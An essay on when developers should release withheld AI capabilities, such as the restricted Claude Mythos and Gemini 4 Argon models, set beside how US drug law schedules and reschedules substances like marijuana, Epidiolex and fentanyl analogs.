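# Criteria for releasing an AI capability that was previously withheld

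## What does it mean to withhold an AI capability, and what is a release criterion?

An AI developer withholds a capability when it builds a system that can do something but keeps that ability from some or all users because it expects harm. In April 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers later release some withheld systems, in whole or in part, but not all. A release criterion is a condition that must be met before access widens. The developer or a regulator states it in advance, and other people can check whether it has been met.

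Such conditions are scarce. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) noted in *Beyond Release* that developers rarely if ever share how they decide on a release. Meanwhile, these decisions have become more consequential. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies hold models far stronger than their public ones. The article also reports that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models, the most capable of their time, for internal use only.

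### What a developer can hold back, and from whom

A developer can withhold a whole model, as Google did in the autumn of 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon. At first the model went only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. A developer can also let people use a model but keep its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which anyone who has them can copy, run and alter. Or it can restrict a single feature. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the example of Google's cloud service for analysing images, which could recognise only the faces of a set list of celebrities, and only for users Google allowed.

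The narrowest way to withhold a capability is to withhold one kind of answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched for general use in June 2026, is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but at launch, requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry went to an older, weaker model. A developer can therefore release a model while still withholding one of its capabilities, so it is better to ask about releasing capabilities than about releasing models.

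Withholding part of a system does not always work. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT often produced offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. As Shevlane points out, users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full capability.

Besides vetting individuals, developers can restrict access by age, country or region, which Solaiman and colleagues call personal eligibility. They enforce these limits by blocking internet addresses or through terms of use. Developers can exclude only the intended group if they can check who belongs to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

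### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of publicised systems along a scale with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Outsiders cannot use a fully closed system and may not know it exists. In gradual or staged release, the developer widens access in steps and studies the risks between them. Hosted access lets people use a model on the developer's servers, typically through a web page. Access through an API, an interface by which other programs call the model, allows more uses, such as building products on top of it. For a downloadable system, the developer releases the weights, and for a fully open one, it also releases everything else, including the training data.

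Staged release doesn't quite fit this scale because it is a way of moving through the levels. Solaiman also separates the choice between gated access, for selected people, and public access from the technical means of delivery. For a capability that a developer already considers dangerous, four positions matter most: internal use, trusted access, a public service, and open weights.

Internal use is a kind of access. Before staff could widely use an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. A company spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents to unreleased models.

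Trusted access is limited to vetted users, often with fewer safeguards than the public version has. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the launch partners listed in *Project Glasswing*, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A public service is open to anyone who signs up, but the model stays on servers that the developer controls. When a developer releases open weights, users can download the model and run it on their own hardware.

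Permission alone doesn't determine what people can do at each position. Solaiman and colleagues separate release, which makes a component available, from access, which is whether somebody can actually use it. They break access down into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces, tools, skill) and utility (languages, kinds of input, documentation). Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, was free to download, but running it locally took at least eight specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $200,000 in hardware. A closed model with a simple chat window may be easier for a malicious person with no technical skill to use. Hardware costs shouldn't be counted as protection, though. Solaiman and colleagues also describe smaller models, trained to imitate a large one, that run on a single processor or a personal computer. The price of using a capability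 falls after release, while the released weights remain available.

### Which steps a developer can reverse

Shevlane explains why some steps are reversible. An AI model is both a file, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which people can use. Publishing the weights shares the file. What Shevlane calls structured access lends people the tool without giving them the file. It requires use controls, which govern who may do what with the model, and modification and reproduction controls, which prevent users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them.

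Shevlane considers sharing only part of the information a poor substitute for structured access, because a user who knows enough to make the technology work can use it for any purpose. He therefore does not count the release of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator, as structured access. OpenAI released it in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, but the smaller versions were weaker at everything, and users could modify whichever version they had.

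A developer can withdraw trusted access or a public service as long as the model runs on the developer's servers. Solaiman records that Meta took down the public demonstration of its science model Galactica within three days. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. A developer cannot withdraw weights it has published. Removing them from hosting sites reduces their reach, but copies people have already downloaded keep working, and nobody can monitor their use. Restricting downloads to approved people is not much safer, since one recipient can pass the file on. Researchers have proposed weights that run only with a secret key, or that stop working when somebody retrains them, but Shevlane calls control over software on other people's computers an uphill struggle.

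A release meant to be reversible can become irreversible by accident. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the first stage. Even when a developer can withdraw a capability, doing so stops only future use. Users keep what they have already made or learned, including any rival model they trained on the original model's answers, a practice known as distillation.

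A company that keeps a model on its own servers also keeps control over decisions about its use. Shevlane accepts that this centralises power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, but replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. He also argues that open release would not distribute this power, because it lets each user use the technology as they like but gives them no say over how others use it. This is a good argument against open release as a remedy, but at present the company mostly does decide, which is a reason to want its conditions in writing.

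### Safeguards, jailbreaks and marginal risk

Safeguards are measures that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers several layers of safeguards, including training the model, intervening while it answers, and policing accounts after launch. One common safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests or answers. Classifiers sometimes miss harmful content and sometimes block harmless content. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that they would miss fewer harmful ones.

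A jailbreak is a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model resistant to all jailbreaks. If that is right, no model could meet a release criterion of "no jailbreaks", so a usable criterion has to be based on how much a jailbreak unlocks and how hard it is to find.

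Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. The US order of June 2026 followed a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic gave the same task to weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, so by its account the bypass had added almost no risk. This was the right comparison to make, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result.

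The marginal risk of releasing a model falls once a competitor releases a similar one, even though the model itself has not changed, because marginal risk is measured against what is already available. Several developers in a row could each correctly report that their release adds little risk compared with the previous one, while the total risk grows large.

### Factors, findings and criteria

A swimming pool can illustrate the remaining terms. Before letting a child into the deep end, an attendant considers the child's age, how crowded the water is and whether a lifeguard is on duty. These are factors, which the attendant must consider but which have no fixed weight or pass mark. To let the child in, the attendant must conclude that the child will be safe in deep water. That conclusion is a finding. Now suppose the pool posts a rule at the entrance that only children whom an instructor has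 watched swim fifty metres without stopping may use the deep end. That rule is a criterion. Parents can read it beforehand, anybody can watch the test, and two attendants would give the same answer.

Developers and scholars writing about release have mostly listed factors to consider. Solaiman, for example, lists concentration of power, unequal performance across social groups, misuse, ease of auditing, accountability for harm, and the value judgments involved in limiting content. She also says that there is no clear standard for when a system is safe for broad release.

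Companies tend to make the release of a withheld model depend on their own judgment. Google was to widen access to Gemini 4 Argon once it was convinced that the model was, in Schenck's words, "sufficiently robust" (*Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). In its April announcement, which Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Anthropic ruled out making Mythos Preview itself generally available and said it needed "to make progress" on safeguards before users could safely have models of that class. It released a public version less than three months after the restriction, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic published test results with that version, but the April announcement had not said which results would be good enough, so outsiders could not have used it to tell whether the model was ready for release.

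Basing release on a finding rather than a preset criterion has some advantage, because a criterion needs a test, and a test becomes less useful once models reach its top score. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of its most objective evaluations, which left the company relying on noisier evidence and its staff's impressions. A developer that had tied release to one of those evaluations could not have used it to measure capability beyond the top score.

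### Why a rule for restricting is not yet a rule for relaxing

A rule for withholding an AI capability often doesn't settle when to release it, because many restrictions begin with suspicion rather than proof of danger. Restricting on suspicion is reasonable because a needless restriction delays use by weeks or months, whereas a mistaken release of weights is permanent. A pool attendant can likewise close a pool because the water looks cloudy, but before it reopens, someone must test a sample, and the staff must already have decided what reading is acceptable.

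The June order was issued without such a settlement. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company began removing access for all users the same day. The statement mentions no condition that would end the order. The government lifted it 18 days later, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the reported technique and government researchers had tested the safeguards. The parties worked out what would suffice only while the order was in force.

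Testing cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, so a restriction based on the possibility of one could last forever. Withholding a model also prevents ordinary use from providing evidence. A rule for relaxing the restriction must therefore specify what evidence would end it and who must produce that evidence. The developer knows the system best but usually earns money from its release. Outside testers are more independent but can test only what they are given access to. If no one is responsible for producing the evidence, the restriction either stays by default or ends when the developer feels ready.

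Drug law is a useful comparison because it governs substances that can both heal and harm, and has written rules for loosening control as well as tightening it. The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules, from I, the strictest, to V. The Attorney General must consider the same eight factors for "control or removal from schedules" (U.S. Code, 2011). Drug manufacturers, medical societies and individual citizens can petition for a change, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's page *The Controlled Substances Act*. Under the text on govinfo, the federal government's publishing site, the Attorney General must request a scientific and medical evaluation from the health secretary before starting proceedings either to control a drug or to remove it from control altogether.

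## How does US drug law decide when to relax control of a substance?

Before 1970, the United States controlled opiates and cocaine under one law, marijuana under another, and stimulants, depressants and hallucinogens under a third, according to the law professor Kreit (2026) in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act*. Congress replaced these laws with a single act and five lists of drugs, called schedules. It drew up the first lists itself and left out alcohol and tobacco. It also gave the Attorney General the power to add a drug later, move it to another schedule (rescheduling) or remove it from the schedules (descheduling). The Attorney General normally delegates this power to the head of the Justice Department's Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA).

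### Eight factors and three findings

Whoever makes the decision must consider eight factors, set out in section 811(c) of the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024). In plain words, they are:

1. how likely people are to abuse the drug, in itself or compared with other drugs
2. what scientists have shown about its effects on the body
3. how much scientists currently know about it in general
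4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now
5. how widespread, lasting and serious the abuse is
6. what risk, if any, it poses to public health
7. how far users come to depend on it, mentally or physically
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled drug, meaning a chemical from which people make that drug

The Attorney General "shall consider" these factors, but two officials could consider all eight with equal care and disagree about the result.

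The findings in section 812(b) are stricter, because the Attorney General must ordinarily make all three findings for a schedule before placing a drug in it. They concern the drug's potential for abuse, whether it has a "currently accepted medical use" in the United States, and how safe it is or how much dependence it causes. For Schedule I, the Attorney General must find a high potential for abuse, no accepted medical use, and a lack of accepted safety even under medical supervision. A Schedule II drug also has a high potential for abuse, and abusing it may lead to severe dependence, but it has an accepted medical use, sometimes only under severe restrictions. Drugs in Schedules III, IV and V all have an accepted medical use, and their potential for abuse and risk of dependence fall from one schedule to the next. Congress defined these lower schedules largely by comparison. A Schedule IV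 drug, for example, must have a low potential for abuse relative to the drugs in Schedule III.

An official deciding whether to relax control of a Schedule I drug can give as much weight as seems right to factors such as the dependence it causes and its risk to public health. Even if both are low, the official cannot move the drug to Schedule III without also finding that it has an accepted medical use. To remove a drug from control entirely, the Attorney General must find that it does not meet the requirements for any schedule.

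The law is less clear about how the factors feed into the findings. The Justice Department's *Questions Related to the Potential Rescheduling of Marijuana* (2024) concedes this, though it says that the two factors about scientific knowledge plainly bear on medical use. Congress also did not say how the findings fit together. A drug with a low potential for abuse and no medical use matches none of the five descriptions. The DEA puts such a drug in Schedule I because it considers a lack of medical use to override everything else. Kreit cites another legal scholar, Robert Mikos, who thinks this reading is mistaken, but it has governed decisions for decades. In practice, then, moving a drug out of Schedule I requires showing that it has a medical use, and evidence that it is milder than people feared is not enough.

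### What each schedule permits

The Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025) describes a closed system of distribution. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies and doctors must register with the DEA, keep records and guard against theft, but patients need not register. A substance's schedule determines what further requirements apply.

| Schedule | Examples | Lawful use | Controls on supply |
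|---|---|---|---|
| I | Heroin, LSD, psilocybin | Federally approved research only | Annual production quotas; a written order for each transfer; manufacturers and distributors must use a safe, steel cabinet or vault |
| II | Fentanyl, methadone, cocaine | Medical use, generally by prescription, with no refills | Same as Schedule I |
| III | Anabolic steroids | Medical use, generally by prescription, with up to five refills in six months | Registration, records and secure storage, but normally no quotas or order forms |
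| IV | Phenobarbital | Same as Schedule III | Same as Schedule III |
| V | Medicines with small amounts of codeine | Any medical purpose; other laws usually require a prescription | Same as Schedule III |

Moving a drug from Schedule I to Schedule II lets doctors prescribe it but leaves the tightest supply controls in place. Most of those controls end only when a drug moves to Schedule III. Even if a drug is removed from the schedules, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must still approve it under a separate law before it can be sold as a medicine.

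### From petition to final rule

Outside petitioners and the health secretary can request proceedings, and the Attorney General can also open them without a request. The DEA may deny a petition if it finds the grounds insufficient. A petitioner can challenge the denial in court, but according to the Congressional Research Service, judges may overturn it only if it was arbitrary and capricious, a hard standard to meet.

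The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is responsible for the scientific and medical evaluation that must come first, and has the FDA prepare it. The Department of Justice considers the evaluation necessary for moves between schedules too, although the provision requiring it does not mention them. HHS fully considers the drug's pharmacology, the state of scientific knowledge about it, the public health risk, dependence and precursor status, but considers only the scientific and medical aspects of the three factors about abuse. It must give its evaluation in writing and recommend which schedule, if any, the drug should be in.

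Since the bill was in Congress, people have disputed how far the health secretary's recommendation binds the DEA. The Senate's version only required the Attorney General to get the secretary's "advice". Doctors, scientists and health officials objected that a law enforcement department lacked the expertise, and the House made the recommendations binding on scientific and medical matters. If HHS recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the Attorney General cannot control it under the ordinary procedure.

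HHS has argued that its scientific conclusions bind the DEA throughout the process, while the DEA has argued that they bind it only at the beginning. The Department of Justice called it a close question and concluded that they are binding until the DEA publishes a proposed rule. After that, the DEA must give them significant deference and may not redo the evaluation, but it can consider contrary evidence, since a hearing would otherwise have little purpose. HHS's overall view on whether a drug has an accepted medical use never binds the DEA, because that question is partly legal: someone must decide how much use counts as "accepted". The DEA therefore cannot settle the pharmacology alone, but it still makes the decisive finding about a restriction it enforces.

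The DEA then begins formal rulemaking. It publishes its proposal, takes comments and offers a hearing at which the parties can present evidence. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2024) is one such proposal, to move marijuana to Schedule III. The DEA must base its final decision on the whole hearing record and on substantial evidence.

Anyone harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court. Judges must accept the DEA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them. They also used to accept its reasonable readings of ambiguous words in the Act, but the Supreme Court ended that general practice in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The DEA's definition of "accepted medical use" is therefore easier to challenge than its findings of fact.

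Newly approved medicines have had a faster route since 2015. If HHS recommends Schedule II, III, IV or V for such a drug, the DEA must issue a rule within 90 days of the recommendation or the notice of approval, whichever comes later. The rule takes effect immediately, before comments and any hearing.

### Three ways round the procedure

Ordinary scheduling can take years, so in 1984 Congress let the Attorney General place a substance in Schedule I temporarily to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety. The Attorney General must give 30 days' notice and consider any comments from HHS, but does not need a full evaluation and needs to consider only three of the eight factors: the pattern of abuse, its scope and seriousness, and the risk to public health. The Attorney General cannot use this power on drugs that are already in another schedule or that the FDA has approved, and no court may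 review the order.

In exchange, the temporary order expires after two years, though it can be extended by one year if the DEA has begun permanent proceedings. The restriction therefore ends unless somebody makes a case for keeping it, while a drug placed in Schedule I by the ordinary route stays there by default. In 1985 the DEA placed benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl, two chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl, under temporary control. The order lapsed in 1986, and the DEA later determined that both were "essentially inactive", according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the ordinary rules, they might have stayed in Schedule I for decades because nobody petitioned to move them.

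Congress can extend a temporary scheduling order past its end date or make it permanent. On 6 February 2018, the DEA placed a class of fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I for two years. Congress extended that order ten times, according to the Congressional Research Service, and in 2025 it made the placement permanent by statute.

The second exception applies when a treaty in force on 27 October 1970 requires the United States to control a drug. The Attorney General can then issue an order placing the drug in whichever schedule seems most appropriate for meeting that obligation. The order requires no findings, HHS evaluation or hearing. In 1977, a federal appeals court held that the Attorney General may use this power only to set the minimum level of control the treaty requires, and must follow the usual scientific process before imposing anything stricter.

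Officials can use the same power to relax control. In April 2026 the Justice Department used a treaty-based order to move state-licensed medical marijuana to Schedule III. The order took effect without formal rulemaking, which is still pending for marijuana as a whole (Congressional Research Service, *Department of Justice Eases Control of Medical Marijuana*, 2026). Kreit thinks this appears to conflict with the 1977 ruling.

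Finally, Congress can schedule, reschedule or deschedule any substance by passing a law, without a scientific evaluation or any of the findings. In 2012, for example, it added two synthetic stimulants and a group of synthetic cannabinoids directly to Schedule I.

### What counts as an accepted medical use

Whether a drug can leave Schedule I depends on whether it has a "currently accepted medical use", a term Congress did not define. The DEA accepts FDA approval as proof. For drugs without approval, it has had to write its own test, and a court rejected its first attempt.

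That version had eight parts. In *ACT v. DEA* (1991), the U.S. Court of Appeals sent it back because a Schedule I drug apparently could not satisfy three of them. For those three, the DEA had asked whether the drug was generally available, whether medical reference works recognised its use, and whether a substantial share of doctors used it. Doctors can hardly make wide use of a drug that federal law forbids them to prescribe, so the restriction in effect blocked the evidence needed to lift it.

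The DEA replaced the test in 1992 with one of five parts, and the same court upheld it in 1994. A drug must pass every part:

1. **The drug's chemistry is known and reproducible.** Scientists must understand the substance well enough to produce standardised doses. According to the National Academies Press' *Rescheduling Criteria*, a listing in an official compendium of drugs is generally enough.
2. **There are adequate safety studies.** These are pharmacological and toxicological studies, using all methods reasonably applicable, from which qualified experts could fairly judge the drug's safety.
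3. **There are adequate and well-controlled studies proving efficacy.** The studies must include clinical trials and show that the drug works against a specific, recognised disorder.
4. **Qualified experts accept the drug.** The DEA looks for a national consensus among experts in evaluating medicines, and a material conflict of opinion among them defeats it.
5. **The scientific evidence is widely available.** Researchers must have published it, or made it available in some other way, in enough detail for other experts to reach their own conclusion.

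The DEA took these standards largely from the law on approving medicines, so meeting them requires much the same evidence as FDA approval. Treatment that doctors are already providing does not count toward meeting them. DEA (2016) refused another petition on marijuana partly because the plant's chemistry varies and there were no adequate safety studies.

In 2023 HHS proposed a second way to establish medical use. Its test has two parts, and a drug must pass both.

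Under the first part, HHS determines whether licensed health practitioners have widespread current experience with the drug under state-authorised programmes, for a use that medical regulators recognise. As evidence, it counts the practitioners with such experience and the regulators that recognise the use. It also considers whether the experience is long and broad enough to reveal benefits and long-term harms.

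The second part requires "some credible scientific support" for at least one of those uses. Favourable studies in peer-reviewed journals count as support, even if they would not be enough for FDA approval, and so do endorsements from expert organisations. Signs of unacceptable safety risks count against the drug, as do published studies in which it did not work and expert advice against using it. HHS treats none of these as decisive. It concluded that marijuana passed, partly because more than 30,000 practitioners were authorised to recommend it across 43 jurisdictions.

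The DEA objected that HHS's approach gives too much weight to state decisions, which states often reach by less rigorous procedures than federal agencies must follow. The Department of Justice sided with HHS in April 2024. Its lawyers reasoned that "accepted" ordinarily means widely used or generally approved, so an official can't decide whether a medical use is accepted while ignoring what doctors do. They added that the FDA can refuse approval for reasons unrelated to medical use, such as missing patent information. The DEA could therefore still treat FDA approval or its own five-part test as sufficient proof, but it had to allow other proof as well.

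This is a sensible reading of the word, but few drugs will ever pass the newer test. Its first part requires that states have already let many practitioners work with the drug while it remained in the strictest federal schedule. The department's lawyers justified the lower scientific standard by pointing to this long clinical experience, and allowed that a new and untried drug might need stronger evidence. For most Schedule I drugs, clinical trials are still the realistic way out of the schedule.

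### Epidiolex, from Schedule I to no schedule

Epidiolex moved from Schedule I to no federal control. It is a liquid medicine made from cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in the cannabis plant. The British company GW Pharmaceuticals developed it to treat Lennox-Gastaut syndrome and Dravet syndrome, two rare and severe forms of epilepsy that begin in childhood. Congress had put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, and the legal definition included compounds extracted from the plant. Cannabidiol therefore began in Schedule I even though no one had made separate findings about it.

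The company could still test the drug, because Schedule I allows approved research. It ran three randomised, placebo-controlled trials with 516 patients, and the FDA approved Epidiolex on 25 June 2018. The approval meant the drug had an accepted medical use, so it could no longer stay in Schedule I.

HHS evaluated cannabidiol against the eight factors and judged its potential for abuse so low that the drug could go uncontrolled. Under the ordinary procedure, the Attorney General could not have overridden a recommendation to leave it uncontrolled. But the DEA considered that a 1961 treaty, the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, required some control, so HHS recommended Schedule V, the least restrictive schedule. The DEA then used its treaty power to issue an order without a hearing or public comment. From 28 September 2018, the order placed FDA-approved cannabidiol medicines in Schedule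 V if they contained no more than 0.1% THC, the main intoxicating compound in cannabis. Other cannabidiol extracted from marijuana stayed in Schedule I.

Congress took the last step through a farm law that did not single out Epidiolex. On 20 December 2018, the law removed hemp from the definition of marijuana, defining hemp as cannabis with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC, the main form of THC. Epidiolex fell below that limit. GW Pharmaceuticals announced on 6 April 2020 that the DEA had confirmed the drug was no longer a controlled substance, and the DEA amended its regulations to match in August 2020.

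Epidiolex was removed from Schedule V because Congress had redefined the legal category. The findings about the drug, including the evidence on abuse, had not changed since 2018. By the time of its removal, Epidiolex had spent about eighteen months under controls that, according to HHS's scientific evaluation, it did not need.

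## How well have the drug-scheduling criteria worked?

Epidiolex left Schedule I because a company could run trials on one purified compound and win FDA approval for it. Nobody has done that for the marijuana plant itself, and after half a century of petitions and lawsuits most marijuana is still in Schedule I.

### Marijuana's slow move towards Schedule III

For decades the DEA found that marijuana failed its five-part test for medical use, as when it refused a petition in 2016. Nearly all states still chose to allow medical marijuana, and 24 states and the District of Columbia have dropped some of their penalties for adults who use it recreationally, according to the Congressional Research Service. In every budget since the 2015 fiscal year, Congress has also barred the Justice Department from spending money to stop the states' medical programmes. Congress was therefore protecting businesses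 that supplied patients with a drug that had no accepted medical use under federal law.

President Biden asked for a review of marijuana's scheduling in October 2022. On 29 August 2023, HHS recommended Schedule III, based on its new two-part test and the experience of at least 30,000 state-authorised practitioners. The DEA objected, but the Justice Department's lawyers sided with HHS in April 2024, and in May Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed moving marijuana as a whole to Schedule III.

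The hearing required for that proposal stalled for about a year, according to Bureaucracy Times' *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (2026), a blog post drawing on a later federal audit. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to speed up the process. He has also complained that federal officials were "slow-walking" the change, according to FDA Law Blog's *Controlled Substances*.

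On 23 April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche moved part of the marijuana supply to Schedule III without waiting for a hearing. His order covers marijuana that a business handles under a state medical licence and any FDA-approved medicine made with THC from the plant. The rest stays in Schedule I. Blanche used the treaty power, which requires no findings or scientific evaluation. He reasoned that several schedules would satisfy the treaties and chose the one closest to what HHS had found in 2023, so the HHS scientific evaluation still shaped the outcome.

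### One plant, two schedules

Since April, marijuana from the same crop has been in Schedule III if it is in a licensed medical dispensary and in Schedule I if it is in a recreational shop. The dispensary can register with the DEA and supply patients who have a doctor's certificate instead of a prescription. It can also deduct business expenses from its federal taxes, which sellers of Schedule I and II drugs cannot do. The recreational shop is still committing a federal crime. Cannabis with little enough THC to count as hemp is not scheduled.

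The three findings in the Act describe a substance, and both shops sell the same one. The shops differ only in how buyers get it, since one has a medical licence and its buyers go through a practitioner. The Department of Justice's press release for the order, *Justice Department Places FDA-Approved Marijuana Products and Products Containing Marijuana* (2026), justifies treating them differently by citing the states' long record of regulating medical marijuana. This is reasonable as policy, because the harm a drug does depends partly on who can get it and how. Trusted access to an AI model rests on the same idea, since different users get the same model under different conditions.

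When the approved medicine Epidiolex left Schedule I, other cannabidiol from marijuana remained there. This is a precedent for the April order, but Epidiolex was moved because the FDA itself had approved it, whereas the order relies on state licences. The federal government now depends on checks that it does not carry out and that vary from state to state.

This Schedule III listing is also unusual. Because of the treaties, the DEA will keep setting production quotas for marijuana and will require permits to import or export it. Growers must sell their harvest to the government at a nominal price and buy it back. Registered dispensaries still don't fully comply with federal law, because a separate statute forbids selling an unapproved drug across state lines. Blanche told the DEA to process early applications within six months and let those applicants operate in the meantime. FDA Law Blog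 reports that by 16 November the agency had registered more than 900 dispensaries in seven states, including Florida and Texas.

### The hearing on the rest

On the day of the order, the Justice Department also announced a new hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III. The hearing began on 29 June 2026, and the DEA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking (NPRM)* page has transcripts for eleven days. The DEA, which had refused this change ten years earlier, now argued for it. It admitted only opponents of the change as outside participants and turned away other groups, including NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. This was partly reasonable, because a hearing on an agency's own proposal needs critics more than allies, but patients and licensed businesses also had a stake in the outcome.

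The opponents' strongest evidence came from one of the government's own witnesses. According to *Marijuana Rescheduling Paused After Federal Watchdog Report* (2026), published by The Drug Report, an outlet hostile to rescheduling, a DEA pharmacologist testified that marijuana passes none of the agency's scientific tests for medical use. Hasse's *Marijuana Rescheduling* (2026) compared the August closing briefs and found that the opponents cited the pharmacologist 25 times, while the government mentioned her once in 50 pages asking the judge to "expeditiously recommend" Schedule III.

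The proceeding stopped again on 29 September, when Judge Derek Julius paused it to consider whether a new audit of drug scheduling belonged in the record. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had published the audit on 23 September. Three opponents had asked for the pause, though Hasse points out in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* (2026) that the auditors had made no finding about cannabis. In October the judge refused to reopen the hearing for testimony but allowed more briefs, according to NORML's *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026).

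The parties had filed those briefs by 6 November. Angell (2026) reports in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the DEA believed the audit did not undermine its proposal, while opponents argued that the procedural failings had damaged the case beyond repair. The judge had not yet ruled, and four years after the presidential request, the ordinary procedure had not produced a decision on marijuana as a whole.

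### What the auditors found in routine cases

Few drugs attract this much attention, so the GAO audit gives a better picture of typical decisions. GAO examined 208 substances on which the DEA acted from 2020 to 2025 and asked officials how they work. Bureaucracy Times' *The Word That Decides Every Drug Sentence in America* (2026) gives the fullest account. For 95 of the substances, the law required the DEA to request and consider an HHS evaluation, and it did so every time. The DEA had published final decisions on 84 of these, and all 84 matched the HHS recommendation.

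So open conflict between the agencies is rare. The count is weaker evidence that the criteria work, because two agencies can agree and both be wrong, and the DEA must accept HHS's scientific conclusions during the early stages. The count also omits undecided cases, where disagreements are likely to be found. Marijuana, for example, had been in dispute since 2023 and had no final rule by the end of 2025. The DEA acted on the other 113 substances, more than half of the total, by routes that did not require an HHS evaluation.

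More worryingly, FDA officials told the auditors that the agency has never defined "potential for abuse", a phrase that appears in the findings for all five schedules, or said what makes the potential "high". Staff rely on "professional judgment". That may be enough when a new drug resembles one already on the lists, because officials can compare the two. But it was not enough for xylazine, an animal sedative that dealers now mix into street drugs, which the officials gave as an example of the difficulty. The FDA took three years to return its recommendation on xylazine, and the DEA had still not finished its own review by the spring of 2026. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from the missing definition.

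The DEA also has no written procedures for evaluating or scheduling substances, or for assigning responsibilities within the division that does the work. FDA staff learn the eight-factor analysis from one another rather than from written procedures. The FDA's agreement with the National Institute on Drug Abuse on how the two consult each other is more than forty years old and refers to FDA offices that no longer exist.

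The DEA told the auditors that the statute was clear and that its scientists were qualified enough to work without a manual. The FDA said that each evaluation was too individual for a written policy to fit. GAO disagreed and warned that the gaps "may pose a risk to the consistency" of future decisions. It recommended that the agencies improve their policies, including those on how staff evaluate substances and arrive at recommendations (Angell, 2026, *Federal Watchdog Agency Says Drug Scheduling Process Has 'Gaps'*). All the agencies involved, including the DEA, agreed to the recommendations, according to The Drug Report.

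The FDA has a point that a rigid definition could give the wrong result for a new kind of chemical. But without one, a petitioner who wants to show that a drug has a low potential for abuse cannot find out what evidence would count. Nobody can review professional judgment part by part, as a court did with the DEA's written test for medical use. The court identified three parts that no Schedule I drug could pass and sent them back to the DEA.

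### Fentanyl's relatives and the two-year order that lasted seven

Fentanyl has been in Schedule II since 1970 because doctors use it to treat pain. A chemist can alter the molecule slightly to make an analog that no schedule lists. In 2015 the DEA began scheduling these analogs one at a time, according to Filter's *DEA Bans More Fentanyl Analogs, Months After Class-Wide Scheduling*. In February 2018 it used its temporary power to place the whole class in Schedule I. It defined the class by chemical structure, as GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) explains, and treated every member as a drug with high abuse potential and no medical use.

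To make the control permanent through the ordinary process before the order expired, officials would have had to evaluate each substance individually. The class may contain up to 24 million substances, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Two Year Emergency Order That Needed Seven Years* (2026). Congress extended the order instead. The first extension ran to May 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*, and the last was due to expire in September 2025. In July 2025, Congress made the control permanent through the HALT Fentanyl Act.

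The case for controlling a whole class of drugs is strong when producers can change the product faster than officials can study it. If the DEA had controlled only single substances, it would always have lagged behind new variants. But this reason for imposing control doesn't help officials decide when to lift it. The order's end date was supposed to force that decision. Congress repeatedly had to choose between extending the order and freeing an entire class that included deadly drugs. It chose to extend each time because there was no practical way to sort the dangerous members from the harmless ones. An expiry date puts useful pressure on decision-makers only if someone can produce the evidence they need before it arrives.

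Some chemicals in today's class of fentanyl relatives may well be harmless. The DEA controlled two inactive relatives of fentanyl in 1985, and that control ended because the temporary order lapsed. Control of an equally inactive chemical in the class today has no expiry date. The DEA still lists members of the class by name, and it added seven to Schedule I in September 2025, two months after the class became permanent.

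### Does control block the evidence needed to lift it?

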